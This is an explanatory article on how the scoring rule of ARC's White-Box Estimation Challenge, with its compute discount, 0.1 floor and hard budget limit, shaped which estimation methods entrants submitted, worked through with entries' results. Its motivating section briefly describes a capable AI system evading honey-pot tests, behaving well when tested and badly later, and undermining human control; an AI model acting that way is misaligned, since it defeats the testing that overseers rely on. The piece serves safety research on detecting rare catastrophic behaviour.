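# How Scoring Rules in AI Safety Competitions Shape the Methods Entrants Submit

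## What an AI safety competition asks for and what it scores

AI safety research aims to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm their developers never intended. In an AI safety competition, an organiser publishes one of the field's problems, outside teams submit solutions before a deadline, and a formula ranks them. The format comes from machine learning. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) defines an AI competition as a task with an objective evaluation function, on which independent teams make many parallel attempts during a fixed period.

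### The parts of a competition

Organisers make four choices that are easy to confuse. The research goal is what they hope to learn. The task is what entrants must produce. The scoring rule is the formula that turns an entry's measured results into its rank, and the prize is what organisers award based on that rank or some other judgement.

The research goal and the scoring rule can differ even in a simple contest. *Challenge design roadmap* (Escalante, Guyon and colleagues, 2024), a guide for competition organisers, describes scoring a classification task by its error rate as a common mistake. In its medical example, this treats sending a sick patient home as no worse than asking a healthy one to take another test. Suppose that two patients in every hundred are sick. A program that declares everyone healthy is wrong 2% of the time. A program that finds both sick patients but raises three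 false alarms is wrong 3% of the time and loses, although any hospital would prefer it. The winning entrant has not cheated, but its program finds none of the sick patients the organisers wanted to identify.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reads it as a caution against putting competitive pressure on a statistical measurement, which competitions do deliberately. The damage varies, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes it in terms of the intended goal G, the proxy M that people optimise, and the discrepancy ξ between them. As people increase M, G may also reach its maximum, in which case the proxy has served its purpose. In the weak form of the law, M and G stop being correlated, so further gains on the proxy probably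 bring no progress on the goal. In the strong form, G falls to its lowest value while M keeps improving.

A milder failure occurs when the winning entry is good at the task but the organisers learn little from it. Escalante and colleagues quote the machine learning researcher Frank Hutter, who says that entrants can usually change every component of their system, and that work on almost any component can raise the score. Among skilled teams, he argues, the one with the most manpower and engineering drive therefore often wins, and it is often unclear why one entry beats another. A company that needs an accurate forecast can accept this, but it is a serious problem for a research organisation that wants new ideas, which are the aim of most AI safety competitions.

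### The white-box challenge

The Alignment Research Center works on the theory of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. In 2026 it ran the White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd, a platform that hosts machine learning contests. White-box methods use an AI model's internal workings, unlike black-box methods, which use only its inputs and outputs.

The models in the white-box challenge are small multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a basic type of neural network. An MLP consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Its width is the number of neurons in each layer, and its depth is the number of layers. Each neuron multiplies each output from the previous layer by a number called a weight and adds up the results. It then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

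In the warm-up round, the networks were 256 neurons wide and 8 layers deep, which makes 524,288 weights. The organisers changed both dimensions in later rounds. They drew the weights at random instead of training them, so the networks do nothing useful. The weights came from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 2/n, where n is the width. This variance keeps signals from growing very large or shrinking toward zero as they pass through the layers.

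Entrants write a program that receives the weights of one such network and a computing budget, and must estimate every neuron's average output over Gaussian inputs, each drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. The true averages have no exact formula. According to AIcrowd's challenge page, the grader instead runs each network on a very large pool of random inputs and uses the resulting averages as its reference. In the second round, that sampling took roughly 15,000 times as much computation as an entry could use, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026).

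Entries return estimates for every layer, but only the final layer's estimates are scored. The organisers explained in AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026) that a single depth makes one well-defined problem, whereas scoring all the layers would mix many together. The score is the raw error (the mean squared difference between an entry's predictions and the reference values) multiplied by a factor that depends on how much of the budget the entry used. Lower scores are better. Most of the prize money was awarded by rank, and a smaller prize went to the algorithmic idea that the Alignment Research Center liked best.

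### Why the organisers want to read the weights

The Alignment Research Center pays for estimates of a random network's average output because it would like to learn whether there are unusual situations in which a much more capable system would undermine human control (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). The obvious way to find out is to run the system on a great many inputs, including "honey pots", which are situations that testers build to tempt it into misbehaving. But a highly intelligent system may not fall for them, and may behave well in every test and badly later.

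Even without deception, rare events are hard to find by testing. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical detector that labels an output catastrophic only when three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is one in 10¹⁸, so estimating it by direct testing would take around 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows how the detector works can estimate the three probabilities separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply them.

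The saving in runs depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. If one hidden cause produced all three together, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, and the product would be too low by a factor of a trillion. Three million runs would probably reveal a cause that strong, since the conditions would occur together in about three of them. A cause that produced all three together once in a billion runs would probably go unnoticed, and the product would still be too low by a factor of a billion. Without billions of runs, evidence for or against such a cause would have to come from examining the system's internals.

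Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes the intended use of this work. Researchers would watch a model during training, record the structure that training adds, and use that record to estimate from the weights how often the model would cause a catastrophe. They would then train the model until the estimate was acceptably small. The research starts with random networks because every network is random before training. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares them to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the inductive step, from random networks to trained ones, to be much harder. The white-box challenge scores work on only part of the base case.

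### Sampling and mechanistic methods

A sampling method estimates a network's average output by running the network on many inputs, while a mechanistic method computes the estimate from the weights instead.

Suppose the neuron's input z is drawn from the standard normal distribution, so its output, max(z, 0), is zero half of the time. Sampling estimates the mean output by drawing N values of z, applying the ReLU to each and averaging the results. The expected squared error of this estimate is the variance of one output divided by N, or about 0.341/N. The typical error is about 0.058 with 100 draws and about 0.0058 with 10,000, so each further decimal place of accuracy requires a hundred times as many draws.

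The mechanistic route computes the average by integrating each positive value of z times its probability density, which gives exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, without sampling. For a normal input with any mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average output is μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ), where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, trace such formulas back at least to work by Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton in 1999. In the white-box challenge, this formula gives the exact average outputs of the first layer, because a weighted sum of independent normal inputs is itself normal.

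The second layer is harder because its neurons receive sums of ReLU outputs, which are not normal. Suppose a second-layer neuron's input is the output of one first-layer neuron minus that of another, and those two neurons have independent standard normal inputs. The difference has mean zero and a standard deviation of about 0.826. If we treat the difference as normal, the formula gives an average output of 0.329, but the correct value is 0.282. Sampling with fewer than 120 draws would be about as accurate as this shortcut, so a mechanistic method is not automatically better. The shortcut works much better in a wide network, because a sum of 256 small contributions is much closer to normal than a difference of two.

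Cumulant propagation is a way to correct the shortcut. Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution in increasing detail. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one, for which they are all zero. The method starts from the known cumulants of the inputs. It updates them exactly at each multiplication by weights, and approximates the update at each ReLU with a series cut off after a certain number of terms. It returns the means after the last layer.

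The user chooses K, the highest order of cumulant to track. Wu and colleagues find that, for a fixed depth, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width n grows, so the method suits wide networks. However, it can require a lot of computation. At width 256, a full table of third-order cumulants has almost 17 million entries, although symmetry and a more compact representation reduce the work.

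Cumulant propagation works less well in deeper networks. AIcrowd's *Problem Setup*, a guide for entrants, explains that neurons in shallow networks are nearly independent, and that correlations between them build up layer by layer. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, on networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions of the method outperformed random sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they began to do worse than sampling once K reached 4. The warm-up round also started at eight layers and width 256, so the organisers were asking for help at about the point where their own method began to have problems.

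Wu and colleagues also tested rare events, the case that matters most for safety. They replaced the last ReLU of a network with a test of whether its input exceeded 3, and estimated how often that happened. With about as much computation as 5,695 random draws, cumulant propagation kept its relative error under 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000. That many random draws would include no such event about 99% of the time. The networks were random and their inputs Gaussian, but the result connects the contest's task to the organisers' motive.

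### What the scoring rule leaves out

The rules allowed any method, including plain sampling. The Alignment Research Center wrote that it ultimately wanted the best-performing algorithm, and that it strongly expected the best ones to be mechanistic. If that is right, ranking entries by error and computation will also select mechanistic methods, without a separate rule requiring them. But if some form of sampling can win, the highest-scoring entries may not serve the research goal. The organisers reported in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) that the best methods in Phase 1, the second round, tended to be variations on sampling.

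The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* cover the smaller, judged prize, which is for the method that most improves understanding of white-box estimation. The guidelines show the organisers' preference for mechanistic methods over entries that rely heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants or opaque code written by language models. The scoring formula has no term for any of these features.

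A rule requiring entrants to use mechanistic methods would be hard to add, because nobody has a formal definition of "mechanistic". Winer acknowledges this and offers a working description, which is that a mechanistic method must not rely on the assumption that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Averaging over 100 samples breaks this rule because it assumes that the samples not drawn are like those that were. A hybrid method that calculates the distribution of activity at layer 4 from the weights and then samples from it breaks the rule for the same reason. A judge could apply the description to a written account of an algorithm, but an automatic grader that receives a program and its predictions could not.

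The Alignment Research Center looked for a formal substitute. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports on a conjecture that some mechanistic method always beats random sampling by at least a small, precisely defined margin. If the conjecture had been true, researchers might have found mechanistic methods by searching for anything that achieved the margin. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which the group checked in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. The margin would have been an imperfect test anyway, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which run the network on evenly spread inputs instead of random ones, often achieve it without being mechanistic.

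## How a compute discount and its floor change the best strategy

The white-box challenge ranks entries by their adjusted score. AIcrowd's *Scoring Model*, a page of the guide for entrants, gives the formula for each test network:

adjusted score = raw error × max(f, C/B)

The second factor is the compute multiplier. C is the computation the entry used, which is mostly a count of floating-point operations (FLOPs). B is the budget, and f is the floor, which the guide sets at 0.1. An entry that uses half its budget scores half its raw error. The multiplier never drops below f, so an entry that uses a thousandth of its budget scores a tenth of its raw error, the same fraction as one that uses a tenth. If an entry goes over budget, the grader replaces its predictions with zeros and sets the multiplier to 1. The leaderboard shows the average over all the test networks.

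### Why the discount needs a floor

With no floor, a program that returned zeros without computing anything would have C/B = 0 and therefore a perfect score of zero, even though its raw error in the warm-up round was about 0.83, worse than random guessing.

Without a floor, the discount would also cause problems in less extreme cases. AIcrowd gave entrants two simple mechanistic methods to start from. Mean propagation tracks only the mean and variance of each neuron, while covariance propagation also tracks how neurons vary together. On the warm-up networks, mean propagation used about 2.7 million FLOPs and had a raw error of 7.5 × 10⁻⁴. Covariance propagation used 404 million FLOPs and had an error about 20 times lower. Both used less than 1% of the budget of 6.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs, so under the actual rule both got the full tenfold discount and the more accurate one won. Without a floor, mean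 propagation would have won by a factor of about seven, because it used 150 times less compute. AIcrowd said it capped the discount so that inaccurate methods that use extremely little compute would not dominate.

### The sampling plateau

A plain sampling entry that runs the network on n random inputs has a raw error of V/n, where V is the variance of the output from a single run, averaged over the final-layer neurons. If each run takes c units of compute, the entry uses C = cn in total.

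While the entry is below the floor, its score is fV/n, which falls as n rises. An entry that stops there is throwing away accuracy it could have had for nothing. Above the floor, the score is

(V/n) × (cn/B) = Vc/B

and n has cancelled. Twice as many inputs halve the error and double the multiplier. The score therefore stays flat from the floor all the way up to the full budget, and this flat stretch is the sampling plateau.

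In Phase 1, the networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and the budget was 2.72 × 10¹¹ FLOPs, enough for about 62,600 runs. skye_nygaard (2026), a participant, quotes the grader's reference score for plain random sampling as 6.47 × 10⁻⁷. These figures imply a V of about 0.0405, from which the rest of the curve can be calculated.

| Inputs run | Share of budget | Raw error | Compute multiplier | Adjusted score |
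|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6% | 4.05 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | 4.05 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3,130 | 5% | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | 1.29 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 6,260 | 10% | 6.47 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 6.47 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 20,000 | 32% | 2.03 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.32 | 6.47 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 62,600 | 100% | 6.47 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 6.47 × 10⁻⁷ |

*A calibrated account of the sampling plateau, plus two negative results* estimated V at 0.0405 from the public test networks and predicted a plateau of 6.24 × 10⁻⁷, 3.7% below the measured value. The gap probably comes from the number of FLOPs assumed per run. Counting only the matrix multiplications gives 4.19 million, which reproduces the prediction, but another entry's graded usage implies about 4.34 million, which would raise the predicted plateau to 6.46 × 10⁻⁷.

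On the plateau, only the product of V and c matters, so entrants gain as much from halving a run's compute as from halving its variance. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published write-ups, lists how much each improvement helped. Replacing random inputs with an evenly spread lattice improved the score by a factor of 1.73, and computing the first layer exactly improved it by a factor of 1.055. The largest gain on the list, a factor of 2, came from sensible engineering that involved no idea about neural networks. Entrants switched from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers, which the grader counted as using half the compute.

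The plateau also removes a reason to use more computation on difficult networks. If the ranking depended only on raw error and each entrant had one pool of computation for the whole test, entrants would run more inputs on the networks with the highest variance. Under the adjusted score, a method that only samples gets the same score on each network whether it uses 10% of the budget or all of it.

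The discount does not change the ranking of pure samplers. Without it, every sampler would use its whole budget and score V/n with n = B/c, which is again Vc/B. The discount matters only for methods whose error does not fall in proportion to computation. Mechanistic methods are the main example, so in practice the rule gives them an advantage of up to tenfold.

### What the plateau does not rule out

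*A bet on a floor, filed before the reveal*, a forum post by a team ranked around 80th, drew a stronger conclusion from this arithmetic. (The "floor" in the title is a lower limit on scores and is unrelated to f.) The team bet that unbiased methods, whose errors average out to zero, could not score below about 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ on new networks. It had checked the algebra in Lean, but the figure depended on the variance the team had measured with its own best techniques, and a better technique would have a lower variance.

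In their reply to *A bet on a floor, filed before the reveal*, the organisers agreed with its arithmetic but said that a score below the plateau was not by itself evidence that someone had evaded the compute count. They wrote that the plateau limits pure Monte Carlo sampling. Analytic methods have no sample count n to cancel, and hybrids that use some compute on analysis before they sample have a different formula for their compute use.

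Sampling methods can also get below it if they choose their inputs well. skye_nygaard used 66,048 input directions from a geometric design that spreads them very evenly, and scored 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ on the public networks with 64% of the budget. According to the census, the error in this entry's tests fell roughly as the number of input sets to the power −1.2. If error falls as 1/nᵃ, where n is the number of samples, the score above the floor is proportional to n¹⁻ᵃ. For random sampling, a is 1, so the score above the floor does not depend on n. With a = 1.2, using only half of the design would make the score about 15% worse, so using the full design is better. When a is below 1, the best strategy is to stop at the floor.

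### Bias and set-up costs

Most mechanistic methods approximate something, and the resulting error does not shrink when the program draws more samples. Suppose a hybrid method samples n inputs but has a fixed squared bias b², perhaps because it handles the last layer with an approximate formula. Its raw error is b² + V/n, and its score above the floor is

Vc/B + b²cn/B

The second term grows with n, so more samples now make the score worse even though they still make the estimate more accurate. The best strategy is to stop sampling exactly at the floor, where the score is Vc/B + fb².

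A set-up cost has the opposite effect. One common hybrid uses a control variate, which is a quantity that fluctuates along with the network's output and whose true average can be calculated from the weights. The program sees how far the control's sample average missed its true average, and corrects its main estimate accordingly. This lowers V, but the calculation costs some amount c_a before the first input is run. With no bias, the score above the floor is

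Vc/B + Vc_a/(nB)

which falls as n rises. Such a method should spend its entire budget, so as to spread the set-up cost over as many samples as possible. At full budget it scores Vc/(B − c_a), so a control variate that takes 20% of the budget has to cut the variance by more than 20% to be worth using. Many do not come close. When updating the survey five days later, jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, described one family of controls that explained at most 0.24% of the remaining error and added 4% to the cost.

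Spending the entire budget is risky because an overrun on a single network turns that network's predictions into zeros. If zeros scored about as badly in Phase 1 as in the warm-up round, one overrun in 50 networks would raise the average score to more than 20,000 times the plateau. To avoid an overrun, the participant pranay212 cut a design from 65,536 pairs of inputs to 56,000, although the full design was more accurate.

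A method with both a bias and a set-up cost has the score

(b² + V/n) × (c_a + cn)/B

Multiplied out, this contains one term that rises with n, b²cn, and one that falls, Vc_a/n. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

n* = √(V·c_a / (b²·c))

and a score of (b√c_a + √(Vc))²/B. If n* samples would leave the entry below the floor, it should go up to the floor instead. If they would cost more than the budget, it should use the whole budget.

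For example, a control variate might use 5% of the Phase 1 budget, cut the variance to a quarter of its plain value and add a squared bias of 10⁻⁶. The formula then gives n* of about 5,600, for a total of 14% of the budget and a score of 3.9 × 10⁻⁷. Stopping at the floor would give a score of 4.2 × 10⁻⁷. Using the whole budget would give the most accurate estimate of the three but a score of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, three times as bad as the best choice and almost twice as bad as plain sampling.

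### How much bias the floor tolerates

Now consider a purely mechanistic method that draws no samples and uses less than a tenth of the budget. Its score is fb². It beats plain sampling only if

b² < (Vc/B)/f

The right-hand side is the raw error that sampling reaches with a fraction f of the budget. At a floor of 0.1, a mechanistic method that uses little compute only has to be as accurate as 6,260 random samples, although the full budget allows 62,600.

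| Floor f | Largest squared bias that still beats plain sampling | Samples it has to match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.47 × 10⁻⁶ | 6,260 |
| 0.5 | 1.29 × 10⁻⁶ | 31,300 |
| 1 (no discount) | 6.47 × 10⁻⁷ | 62,600 |

Phase 1's simpler analytic methods came close to meeting the first of these limits. The census reports that methods tracking only means and covariances got stuck at adjusted scores of about 8.6 to 9.3 × 10⁻⁷. At the floor, those scores correspond to squared biases of about 9 × 10⁻⁶, which exceeds the limit by less than half. With a floor just under 0.07, the same methods would all have beaten plain sampling.

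However, they had to compete with entries that were much better than plain sampling. Team Puffi's entry #327950 combined a geometric design with an analytic control variate and scored 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ on the public networks. A method at the floor needs a squared bias under 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ to beat it. One participant, trim_qewas, tested whether tracking means and covariances could ever be enough by giving such a method their true values at every layer. According to jamesrahenry, this idealised version would score 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, which implies a raw error of about 5.5 × 10⁻⁷. It would beat #327950 with the discount but lose badly without it, since #327950 had a raw error of 1.9 × 10⁻⁷.

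Accuracy within the limit is also not enough if the method uses too much compute. Team Puffi's mechanistic entry, #327725, improved on cumulant propagation and reached a raw error of 2.66 × 10⁻⁶, well inside the limit for a method that uses little compute. But its adjusted score was 1.65 × 10⁻⁶, which implies a multiplier of about 0.62. If it had reached the same accuracy with a tenth of the budget, it would have scored 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ and comfortably beaten plain sampling.

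Even an analytic method that misses the limit can be useful when blended with sampling. If the two estimates have unrelated errors, their best weighted average has a squared error of b²v/(b² + v), where b² is the analytic estimate's squared bias and v = V/n is the sampling variance. This is smaller than the squared error of either estimate alone. Above the floor, the blend's score rises with n, so sampling should still stop at the floor. With a squared bias of 9 × 10⁻⁶ and plain sampling, the blend would score about 3.8 × 10⁻⁷, ignoring the compute used by the analytic part.

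*Complementary errors beat either branch*, an entry in Phase 2, which used different networks, followed this recipe closely. It weighted covariance propagation at 0.75 and sampling at 0.25, and used 9.345% of the budget. The correlation between the two errors was 0.04. With so little correlation, three-to-one weights are ideal when covariance propagation has a third of sampling's squared error, and blending should then reduce its squared error by 25%. The write-up reports that blending lowered the score by 24.85%.

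### The algebra against two entries

*Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, the write-up of entry #324497, starts with covariance propagation and tests three refinements of how it handles pairs of neurons at each ReLU. None helped, and the theoretically exact one was the worst. The write-up explains that the original method contains two errors that partly cancel, so removing one exposes the other.

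The analytic method scored 6.62 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the plateau. Its squared bias was therefore about ten times the limit, and the team was right to abandon it under this rule. If its compute grew in proportion to depth from the 404 million FLOPs of the eight-layer version, it used about 0.6% of the budget. With that much compute, plain sampling could run about 370 inputs and would have a raw error of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ for the analytic method, so the analytic method was more accurate for the same compute. The score did not reflect this advantage because the floor gives no extra credit for using less than 10% of the budget.

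The team switched to a sampler that runs each input x together with its mirror image −x and adjusts the set so that its covariances are exactly right. With 5,000 inputs, it used 7.97% of the budget and scored 3.85 × 10⁻⁷. With 10,000, it used 15.93% and scored 2.88 × 10⁻⁷. The algebra predicts an improvement to 3.07 × 10⁻⁷, because the run with 5,000 inputs used less compute than the floor. On a separate set of 100 public networks, the error fell by 42% instead of the predicted 50%, and the score would have improved by only 8%. One result is better than predicted and the other is worse, so the differences are probably due to the choice of networks.

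The write-up describes using 10% of the compute budget as the single best choice, with any lower or higher share strictly worse. Its own derivation contradicts this, because every share from 10% to 100% should tie. The team's best entry used 16%. The algebra does support the team's observation that an entry can lose to an otherwise identical one that uses more of its budget.

In a more detailed test, Kiraz (2026) submitted the same lattice sampler with six different numbers of inputs (*Compute-Aware Randomized QMC for Deep ReLU Mean Estimation*, entry #327792).

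| Inputs run | Share of budget | Raw error | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 18.85% | 2.123 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.001 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 18,500 | 29.00% | 1.154 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.345 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 20,000 | 31.35% | 1.062 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.327 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 21,200 | 33.22% | 1.027 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.411 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 27,000 | 42.28% | 8.491 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.590 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 40,000 | 62.58% | 6.114 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.827 × 10⁻⁷ |

Raw error falls with each row of the table, but the score is best near 20,000 inputs. All six versions are above the floor, so an ideal random sampler would get the same score in every row.

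The formula for n* cannot explain the dip, because this method is unbiased by design and needs almost no set-up computation. Kiraz attributes the dip to the lattice, which covers the input space poorly with few points and, with many, improves accuracy too slowly to justify the extra computation. Going from 12,000 to 20,000 inputs took 67% more computation and halved the error, while going from 20,000 to 40,000 doubled the computation and reduced the error by only 42%.

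The exact location of the minimum is uncertain, because the three versions closest to it differ by less than 3% on 50 networks. Another participant, ely2sh, found that just rotating the whole set of inputs could change the error on a single network by a factor of 2.9 to 5.4.

Kiraz had expected a hybrid of analysis and sampling to win. One hybrid used 10.81% of the budget, where a raw error below 5.99 × 10⁻⁶ beats plain sampling. Its error was 5.83 × 10⁻⁶, so its score of 6.31 × 10⁻⁷ was just under the plateau, but the pure lattice sampler's score was lower still by almost a factor of two. Kiraz takes this as evidence against the approximations in these hybrids, whose bias built up over 32 layers, but not against mechanistic methods in general.

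### Whether the floor was 0.1 or 0.5

One version of AIcrowd's challenge page gives the multiplier as max(0.5, C/B), which would have made the rule five times less tolerant of bias than the guide's floor of 0.1. The 0.5 probably comes from an early draft, because the same version gives a warm-up budget of about 3.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs, half the real grading budget. The organisers confirmed the real figure, 6.8 × 10¹⁰, in AIcrowd's *Feedback & Suggestions* thread, and the guide gives the same number. AIcrowd's *Changelog* (2026) for the grading software, which covers the week around the warm-up round's opening, records no change to the floor.

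The floor in Phase 1 was certainly 0.1. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 update* (2026) lists it as unchanged, and Kiraz's results confirm it, since the 12,000-input version scored 0.1885 times its raw error, which would have been impossible with a floor of 0.5. AIcrowd's Phase 2 announcement lists many new rules but no new floor, and the blended entry that stopped at 9.345% was evidently aiming for 10%.

If the floor had been 0.5, Kiraz's six results would have ranked differently. The 40,000-input version would have been the best of the six, with a score of 3.8 × 10⁻⁷, and the 20,000-input version would have scored 5.3 × 10⁻⁷. A higher floor gives samplers a reason to use more of the budget and requires mechanistic methods to be more accurate to compete.

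### Other ways to combine accuracy and cost

An organiser could add a charge for computation instead of multiplying by it:

score = raw error + λC/B

where λ is the price of using the whole budget. This version needs no floor, because a program that returns zeros still has its raw error of 0.83. The plateau also disappears. A pure sampler now has one best number of inputs, n = √(VB/(λc)), at which half of its score is error and half is the charge.

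The difficulty is choosing λ, which has to be in the same units as the error. To make a plain sampler stop at 10% of the Phase 1 budget, the organisers would have needed λ = 6.47 × 10⁻⁵. But if entrants reduced Vc to a seventh of its original value, about what the best public entries achieved, the ideal share of the budget would fall below 4%. As methods improved, the rule would increasingly reward saving computation over gaining accuracy. Under the multiplicative rule, a 1% reduction in error is worth the same as a 1% reduction in computation above the floor, however small the errors become. This is an advantage when nobody knows in advance how accurate the winners will be.

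Weighted sums work better when the organisers can put the criteria on similar scales. A competition built around language-model checkpoints uses a weighted sum of signal quality, ranking consistency and compliance with scientific knowledge domains, according to its *Evaluation Metric* page. Like λ, the weights determine how much of one criterion an entrant should give up for another.

Organisers can also report performance and compute separately. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on an unrelated reasoning-puzzle competition, gives the top result as 24% accuracy at $0.20 per task. When there are many entries, those that no other entry beats on both accuracy and cost form a frontier.

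A frontier would have shown some Phase 1 results that the adjusted score hid. Covariance propagation would have looked better than plain sampling at around 0.6% of the budget. Team Puffi's mechanistic entry would not have been on the frontier, because Kiraz's 12,000-input sampler was more accurate with less than a third of the computation. A frontier would not have ranked Kiraz's six versions against one another, since each larger version was more accurate but used more compute. However, #324497 beat the 12,000-input version on both accuracy and compute, and #327950 did the same to the 40,000-input version. A frontier has no single winner, so an organiser awarding a first prize would still have to pick a budget or an exchange rate between accuracy and compute.

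The Alignment Research Center's disproved conjecture about beating random sampling used a different measure, the cumulative squared error, which adds up a method's squared error over budgets of every size. For random sampling the sum is V + V/2 + V/3 and so on, which grows without limit. A method whose error falls even slightly faster can have a finite total. Hilton and colleagues no longer make this a research priority, but still sometimes find it a helpful target to give AI systems. It would be impractical as a contest score because no grader can run every budget. It would also reverse the adjusted score's treatment of bias, because any fixed bias, however small, makes the total infinite. A method would therefore have to keep getting more accurate as its budget grew.

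## Compute limits and the work of counting compute

The white-box challenge discourages extra computation with both a discount and a hard limit. While an entry stays within its compute budget, its score changes smoothly with the share of the budget it uses. If it exceeds the budget on any network, the challenge replaces its predictions for that network with zeros and applies no discount to them.

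If the compute multiplier kept rising past 1, an entry that normally used its full budget and went over by 1% on one network in 50 would have a score about 0.02% worse. Under the actual rule, a single failure in 50 adds about 0.017 to the average, based on the warm-up error for zeros of about 0.83. That makes a score of 10⁻⁷ more than 160,000 times worse.

Returning zeros was nearly as bad on the deeper networks of Phase 1. Because only the last layer counts toward the score, skye_nygaard returned zeros for 30 of the 32 layers. The average error over all layers was 0.744, which implies about 0.79 for each layer of zeros.

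AIcrowd's *Estimator Contract*, the specification for entrants' programs, explains why failures get no discount. A program that returns zeros on purpose gets the floor multiplier, which would give it a score of about 0.083 in the warm-up round. The organisers wanted a failed run to score worse than that. The challenge page lists other failures with the same penalty, including crashes, outputs of the wrong shape and running out of memory.

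### Staying clear of the limit

Because of this risk, pranay212 cut a design of 65,536 pairs of inputs to 56,000. According to pranay212's write-up, *BCH Orthogonal-Array Cubature for Deep Random ReLU MLPs*, the full design left almost no spare budget on difficult networks. One version with 62,000 pairs also triggered the grader's watchdog, which stops programs that run too long.

The score improved after the cut. An earlier graded version with about 62,000 pairs had a raw error of 1.44 × 10⁻⁷ and an adjusted score of 1.40 × 10⁻⁷, which implies it used about 97% of the budget on average. The first version with 56,000 pairs had a higher raw error, 1.55 × 10⁻⁷, but a better score, 1.33 × 10⁻⁷. It used about 86% of the budget, partly because it also needed less compute for the first layer.

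For an entry scoring 1.23 × 10⁻⁷, as pranay212's final version did, a 10% improvement is worth about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸. Because of the penalty, an improvement that brings some chance of failure worsens the expected score unless that chance is below about one in 70 million per network. No one can measure a probability that small by testing. The risk also grows with the number of networks, so an entry that fails on one network in a thousand has a 5% chance of failing at least once in 50 networks and a 63% chance in 1,000. Entrants did not know how many networks the private re-evaluation would contain.

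The hard limit therefore favours methods with predictable compute use. Samplers that skip inactive neurons use more compute on some networks than on others. In a reply to AIcrowd's Phase 1 update, the participant thylinao reported that the count varied by a factor of 1.14 in their own team's entry and 4.7 in another. The August update of *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that the entrant nitiz_khanal chose a sample count that would fit the budget even if the program could skip nothing. Any computation the program did skip then lowered the multiplier, so the safety margin was not wasted.

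The discount makes this kind of caution cheap, because a plain sampler on the plateau loses nothing by staying well away from the limit.

Time and memory also had hard limits. The *Estimator Contract* allows 64 GB of memory in Phase 1. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that when the participant hyojun_kwon tried fourth-order cumulant propagation, it ran out of memory at 61.5 GB on 16-layer networks and at 122 GB on 32-layer networks. Team Puffi got a more compact version to run, but an elaborate mechanistic method can still run out of memory before it reaches the limit on operations.

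The published time limits were also unreliable. The grading software's code set limits of 30 seconds per prediction and 60 seconds overall, but thylinao found an entry that had taken 64.8 seconds on one network without a penalty. By then, thylinao's team had rejected several approaches because they would take more than 30 seconds.

### How the meter works

AIcrowd counts operations with flopscope, a library that entrants use in place of NumPy, Python's standard numerical library. Flopscope calculates how many operations to count for each function call from the sizes of the arrays involved. According to AIcrowd's *flop counting model*, the main reason to count operations instead of timing code is that the same code gets the same count on any hardware.

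The product of two 512 × 512 matrices has 512² entries, each of which takes 512 multiplications and 511 additions, for a total of 268,173,312 operations. The team amalgonim measured exactly this total for 32-bit numbers in *Where the closure family's floor actually is*. The *flop counting model* page counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which would roughly halve the total.

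The meter cannot count work done in ordinary Python or other libraries, so in Phase 1 the grader timed it. The total compute for a network was

C = F + λR

where F is the number of counted operations, R is the time spent outside the counter in seconds, and λ is the exchange rate, set at 10¹¹ FLOPs per second. AIcrowd's *Flopscope Primer* explains that this let participants use any Python code they liked while still paying for it. With the Phase 1 budget, 2.72 seconds of outside time used up everything, and 27 milliseconds used 1%.

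The time charge applied even to programs that did all their arithmetic inside flopscope, because each call to the library takes a little time to set up. On its own machine, amalgonim found that the time charge for joining two arrays was 2.7 times the charge for the counted operations. The team estimated that the time charge on AIcrowd's machines was about 600,000 FLOPs per call. This is trivial compared with a large matrix multiplication, but it adds up when a program splits its work into many small pieces.

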